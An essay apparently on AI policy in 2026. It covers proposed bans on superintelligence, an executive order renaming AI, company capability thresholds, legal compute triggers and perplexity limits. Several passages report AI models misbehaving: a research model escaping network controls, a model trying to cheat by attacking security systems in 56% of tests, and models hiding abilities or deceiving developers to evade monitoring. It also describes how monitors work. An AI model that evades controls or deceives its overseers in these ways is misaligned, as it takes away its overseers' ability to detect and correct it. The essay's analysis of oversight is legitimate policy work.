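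### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Toner recommended "superintelligence" as a name for AI far beyond today's because such AI still seemed distant. The Future of Life Institute also relied on superintelligence seeming distant when it published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on its development. The statement described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

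The threshold was so far above existing products that people could support the ban and keep using chatbots. A ban on "AGI" would have started an argument about whether it already covered some of those products. The statement's definition could also be loose, because misreading it carried no legal penalty.

A bill has to define such terms more strictly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Penalties would run up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

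Published descriptions of the bill differ on what it would ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that requires systems to exceed human performance across "most domains". The first version is close to some definitions of AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that today's best models already meet it. The second is harder to meet, but still much easier than outperforming every human at essentially everything. Whether a company's existing product was a crime could therefore depend on whether the law covers systems that only match human performance.

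Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. This part of the definition is much closer to the takeover arguments, because it applies to a dangerous system even if that system is worse than people at many ordinary tasks. This capability would be difficult to test, because letting a system try would be unsafe.

According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Senate and House versions of the proposal were both still in committee after the November midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers, so the proposal may do better in the next Congress, although its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that many voters cared about AI, but that it is not yet clear what Congress will do.

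### Executive Order 14434

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He wanted government documents to call it "super intelligence" instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

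Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. For now, the new term has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set.

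The US executive branch's current definition of "super intelligence" includes spam filters, since they predict which messages are unwanted. It also includes the machines Legg and Goertzel hoped for, which they needed the term "AGI" to distinguish from programs like spam filters.

The White House justified the change in a fact sheet, saying that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current technology, while "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation. The reports also describe a political aim. AI had become unpopular, and in one poll 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The title of Trump's order announces a new era, but signing the order did not make any AI system more capable.

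The order's immediate legal effect is small. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump has gone further in public, writing in October that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

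On 28 November he added that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

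### The definition due in November

The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". There was no public sign of a proposal by the beginning of December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only had to send the text to the president. Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't say whether anyone will publish it.

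Kratsios has to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If he limited it to systems above some tested level of ability, "Super Intelligence" would mark a threshold again, though perhaps not the one safety researchers mean. If he kept the present scope, the term would cover nearly all software that makes predictions, and it could permanently stop marking a threshold.

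The order gives him little help with the first option. It calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities in its opening section, which says that current systems "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity". Nobody could use these phrases to test a model. Congress would also have to pass any new statutory definition, and from January the president's opponents will control both chambers.

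Mondaq warns that federal terms could come to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and company rules. A company might then have to check whether a federal "SI" requirement and a state "AI" requirement applied to the same product, which would add legal work even if no rule became stricter or weaker.

### What the new name does to the threshold

A word can mark a threshold only if some things fall below it. In the 2025 statement, every existing AI system fell below superintelligence, so readers could tell which systems the ban concerned. Under the executive order, no AI system falls below "Super Intelligence," so the term marks no threshold. The problem with "AGI" is different, since it misleadingly suggests one sharp line where there are several blurred ones.

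Policy statements become hard to interpret as a result. At the United Nations, Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence". If he meant AI in general, this was an ordinary promise to support an industry. But people who use the word as the 2025 statement did would hear a promise to encourage what its signatories wanted to prohibit. Common Dreams described him as apparently unaware of the older meaning.

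Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* takes this to be about AI governance in general, which seems right. But Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence in the narrower sense. A foreign diplomat who heard both in the same week could not tell from the word alone whether Kratsios had rejected a treaty covering every AI product or only one covering machines that might escape human control.

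The change also undermines Toner's reason for preferring "superintelligence", because the word's meaning shifted even though the technology is distant. People can change a word's meaning without building anything, and only a week after his speech, Trump issued an order that applied "superintelligence" to all AI.

Trump's control over the word is also limited. His order binds the executive branch, but he can't make researchers, courts or other countries follow it. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* judged in November that the new term had failed to find acceptance. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) still explained the researchers' meaning and warned of confusion. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but a few executives using the term out of politeness is weak evidence that usage has changed.

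People who write contracts and laws can protect themselves by defining their terms in the text. OpenAI and Microsoft could give "AGI" a private meaning, even one based on profits, and neither could change it without the other's consent. Sanders and Casar define "Artificial Superintelligence" in their bill, so the executive order would not change what the bill prohibits. The 2025 statement is more vulnerable to a change in terms, because much of its force depends on the public understanding a single word. If an official repeated its demand in the language of the order, the ban would cover even spam filters. A demand to ban AI that can disempower humanity would mean the same thing under either name.

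## Specific capability triggers in company rules, laws and international proposals

A careful definition keeps a trigger's meaning stable, but somebody still has to choose what the trigger should detect. Critics of the word "AGI" say companies and governments would coordinate better if they attached specific duties to particular abilities. AI companies have been trying this since 2023, and some of their triggers were met in 2026.

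### If-then commitments

The AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky calls such rules if-then commitments in an introduction published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank. In a follow-up on which abilities might serve as tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) gives their general form: once a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards working, and must hold the model back until those safeguards work.

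A working commitment has to specify a capability, a test for it and a required response. Suppose the capability is guiding a biology graduate through the production of a dangerous virus. To test for it, virologists could compare the plans that graduates write with and without the model. If the model makes the plans workable, the developer has to block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it. A developer that already has good safeguards in place can release the model without delay.

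People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same commitment if it is tied to a specific capability, and they don't have to define AGI. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help with weapons expects never to have to act on the commitment, while someone who expects such help next year gets a plan in advance. By contrast, the Microsoft–OpenAI clause clearly stated what would happen at AGI, the end of Microsoft's rights, but had no agreed test for whether AGI had been reached.

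Developers also have to set the trigger below the dangerous level, because they test only at intervals. The time horizons that METR measures have recently doubled about every four months. If a developer tested every six months and set its trigger at 16 hours, a model could have a horizon of about 45 hours before anyone noticed.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks of roughly this form. OpenAI announced its version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the Google DeepMind version compared here is from September 2025.

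| Company | Dangers with thresholds | Closest match to strategic awareness | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which it studies without setting thresholds | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated AI research | Sabotage by a model with wide access and some skill at deception | Anthropic |
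| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, AI research | Enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control | Google's own governance bodies |

None of the three has a threshold for strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. Google DeepMind comes closest, with a threshold for the two abilities that Phuong and colleagues tested in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is understandable because a model with strategic awareness might hide it from testers. A framework could still require an audit like TRACE for results from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

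The lists of dangers also change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed manipulation from its main framework and would deal with it through terms of service and monitoring. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and weapons, so the list OpenAI gives regulators is longer than the one in its main framework.

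Anthropic also has two documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as proof that a company will write one framework for the law and another "for real". That may be unfair, because a law can require things that a company's own policy doesn't need. But readers need both documents to know which triggers bind these companies.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

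Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures. The company now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. These reviews happen whether or not a model has reached a danger threshold, so they could catch problems that the thresholds miss.

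### Astra and the Critical threshold

The fullest record of a trigger in use concerns hacking. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find flaws of every severity that the makers of many well-defended, important systems don't know about, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
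- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI took another three and a half weeks to reach a firm conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model found new flaws in both and chained them, so that just opening a web file could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

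This is much better evidence than anyone offered for the claim that Astra is AGI. The condition was public, OpenAI replaced a test that training data might have contaminated, and the experts' results were directly relevant to the threshold as worded.

The threshold also changed what OpenAI did. Its framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level, even if no release is planned. On 7 August the company stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use instead of only some of it.

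OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators, and the most serious cases go to staff. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of these is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The trigger led to a real expense, because the system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

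But it did not delay the release for long. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

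A company can keep a trigger while weakening the response it requires. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model rated above medium risk. The rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so that rule might not have stopped Astra either. But Fortune reported that the 2025 version of its policy also let OpenAI consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

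The decision to release Astra depended on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, had argued that nobody could tell how much assurance would suffice. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, but the calculation shows that a large improvement can still leave a lot of risk.

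OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging unless Astra recognised that it was being tested. The framework has a threshold for hacking skill but none for the ability to recognise tests.

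### What the triggers required and what incidents prompted

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work several times in 2026. Written thresholds explain only some of these decisions.

| Response | What prompted it | Did a written threshold require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI stops running models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face incident | No |
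| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, summer | Mainly the same incident, though OpenAI also cited early evidence about Astra | At most partly |
| OpenAI stops Astra work that lacks stricter security, August | It could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, in substance |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking functions, September | The Critical designation | Yes, as part of its safeguards |
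| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models, September | A model in training got past network controls | No |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | OpenAI named no capability threshold |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November to January | Its own decision to be more cautious | No |

In its August account, OpenAI gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the first two causes are hard to separate. In its September account, it links the two-week pause to the incident and says it held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter standards. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August.

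The second stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a fault in the network's address system to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the thresholds. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it took no part in the attack. The attack therefore came from a system below Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards throughout development. OpenAI believes the protections on its released products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to the test.

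Written triggers, as well as incidents, can make companies act. The August restrictions on Astra followed from a threshold, before anyone reported that Astra had caused harm. Incidents can reveal failures that nobody put on a list, but a threshold can prompt a response before the first failure. Waiting for that failure could be disastrous if it is a takeover or a pandemic.

### Anthropic's biological levels and its promise to pause

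A company can act on a capability threshold without knowing whether a model has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it didn't claim that the model definitely could. Waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model with weaker protections while experts debated whether it had crossed the threshold.

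Anthropic's current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model may speed up experts' work without letting them create something new. But the line between speeding up work and enabling something new is blurred, and Anthropic decides where to draw it.

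Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier commitment had a real problem, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. However, the new condition makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

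Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company postponed the first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) links the delay to safety in its headline, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that it did not follow an incident or a credible worry about one.

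Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could end them at any time. A voluntary delay can do as much good as a required one, but competitors can't plan around it, and outsiders can't accuse the company of breaking a commitment if it resumes early.

### What sets off duties in law

Laws could bind all the developers in a market at once, but most use computing power and revenue, rather than dangerous capabilities, to decide which developers have duties.

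| Law | What brings a developer under it | Where capability comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission can consider a smaller model's abilities and reach |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 calculations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use |
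| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly the same limits as in California | Large developers must publish a safety framework |

Computing power does not directly measure danger, but it is a practical legal trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody could determine whether the model would be able to design a virus, and an auditor can check it afterwards.

The laws then require the developer to look for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to explain how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. A company could comply with a weak threshold, although the public could see that it was weak.

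A fixed amount of computing power also becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that needed just over 10^26 calculations for a model in 2026 could build an equally capable one in 2028 with about 10^25, well below California's threshold. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but they have to keep doing so, and a lower threshold covers more harmless models.

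California's law also has a trigger based on a model's behaviour. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Of these legal triggers, this is the closest to the worry about strategic awareness. But it works only if the developer notices the deception, which a more capable model would be better at hiding.

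### Proposals for a shared limit

Several company leaders now say they want limits that apply to everyone. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures apply regardless of what a company's models can do, so they could help people check whether a model has reached a capability trigger, but they don't define one.

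*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued two weeks earlier that companies should slow their progress so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would pace AI development as a whole, in addition to the waiting period before a model may help build its successor. An agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power, but it gives no threshold values. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter also names automated AI development, so that threshold has support beyond the companies' own frameworks.

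OpenAI has proposed a number instead. In a post a week before Amodei's, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives probabilities p1, p2 and so on to the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pN)^(1/N)

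Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying 2, 4, 4 and 8 gives 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the perplexity. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki believes surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity might cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. The limit would also work the same way whether people or AI did the research. He expects AI could drive fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, faster than monitoring methods improve.

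Mint's *Explained* sets out the weaknesses that Pachocki himself sees in perplexity as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Near that limit, small reductions in perplexity could bring large increases in ability.

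The third weakness is serious because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over that period, the length of tasks that leading models could complete with 50% success grew from a few minutes of human work to several hours. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly all of this progress. Thezvi still considers the measure useful, and quotes a METR employee's personal view that it is a better measure than computing power because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

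IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify what milestone would let developers continue, how it would be measured or who would check. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman partly answered the first question in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggest that the test for passing the first limit should be monitorability, which is how reliably people and automated monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", to be used with other evaluations, and accept that applying the standards will take judgement.

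This pairing is promising because it deals with part of the problem of strategic awareness without having to measure it. Once a model passed a general limit, its developer would have to show that people could still see what it was doing. But perplexity alone, like the term "AGI", doesn't identify a specific danger, so it could only be used to decide when to examine a model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

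### Known and unknown danger points

Economists have tested whether people cooperate better when they know where a danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published two sets of experiments, in 2012 and 2014, on how countries might respond to a tipping point in the climate. Groups of ten players decided how much money to give to a common effort. If the group gave too little, every player lost a large sum. Before deciding, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

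Most groups avoided the disaster when the players knew exactly how much they had to give, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that the required amount lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference.

A simplified game shows why. Suppose ten players can each give up to 20 tokens worth €1 each, and every player loses €30 if the group gives fewer than 150. If the other nine have each given 15, the tenth can avoid the loss by also giving 15. Giving 14 would save €1 but lose €30. So once the players trust each other to give 15, none of them gains by giving less.

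Suppose the required amount is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200. Within that range, each extra token lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €3 to the ten players together but only 30 cents to the player who gives the token, which costs that player €1. The group would therefore do best if everyone gave everything, but each player does better by holding tokens back.

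Which of these games people are playing depends on the width of the range. If the range covers W possible amounts, one more token is worth €30/W to the giver, which is more than €1 only if W is below 30. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in their 2014 experiments, where groups often succeeded when the uncertainty was small and nearly always failed when it was large.

This supports the claim that specific thresholds help people coordinate, but less strongly than it first appears to. The players who failed had often agreed on a target, but they still didn't know at what point the disaster would happen. If governments agreed to stop at a certain score on a hacking test, they would know when the rule applied, but they might still doubt that the next model would be dangerous. Any government with such doubts would be tempted to go slightly further.

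AI differs from the game in other ways too. The players pooled their contributions, so one generous player could make up for a selfish one. If a single company can build a dangerous system, the restraint of all the others may not be enough. The players also had small sums at stake and faced the same known loss, whereas companies expect large profits from going ahead, and some of their leaders doubt that the danger exists.

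The experiments, however, had no inspectors or penalties. With both, governments might keep to a limit even if they were uncertain about the danger, as long as everyone could see who had crossed it. A specific trigger would help because an inspector could check it. The experiments also suggest that research into where AI becomes dangerous could do more for cooperation than further agreement on how terrible a catastrophe would be.

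### Blurred, gamed and incomplete triggers

Defenders of a broader word can object that specific triggers are often vague too. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to attack "many" systems that are "hardened", and someone has to decide what those words mean. The GreaterWrong critique also raised the concern that the High threshold required AI to automate attacks, when AI might help human hackers enormously before it could automate them.

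When a threshold is unclear, a developer can take precautions as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Anthropic did it with Claude Opus 4. Disagreement among experts then leads to precautions instead of delaying them. This works only if the developer tests thoroughly for the capability, since a company that runs few tests will find little evidence either way. An outside evaluator with its own tests would make it harder for a company to get away with testing too little.

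Companies can also game specific triggers by choosing easy tests, stopping training just short of a limit, or improving a model in ways that the limit doesn't measure. Under a perplexity limit, for example, companies would benefit from putting more effort into later stages of training. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they wanted to. Using several measures would help, because a company would have to distort all of them in the same direction. Evaluators who work inside the company could also ask why it chose a particular test.

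Vague triggers are even easier to manipulate than specific ones. A company that does not want to be seen as having reached AGI can choose a stricter definition without running another test, whereas to deny that Astra is Critical, it has to explain away working attacks on a real browser.

The most serious objection is that lists of triggers leave out some dangers. Someone writing triggers before the Hugging Face incident might not have thought of hundreds of agents finding a way to cooperate, and none of the three frameworks has a threshold for it. A model that passes every listed test may look safer than it is. Reviews at every stage, incident reports and a general limit can catch some unlisted dangers, but none would do so reliably if a model had learned to behave well whenever people were checking.

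An incomplete list can at least be corrected. After the July incident, OpenAI could see that it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and within about five weeks it had extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If its only rule had been to take special care once it had built AGI, people would have been left arguing over whether the rule applied.
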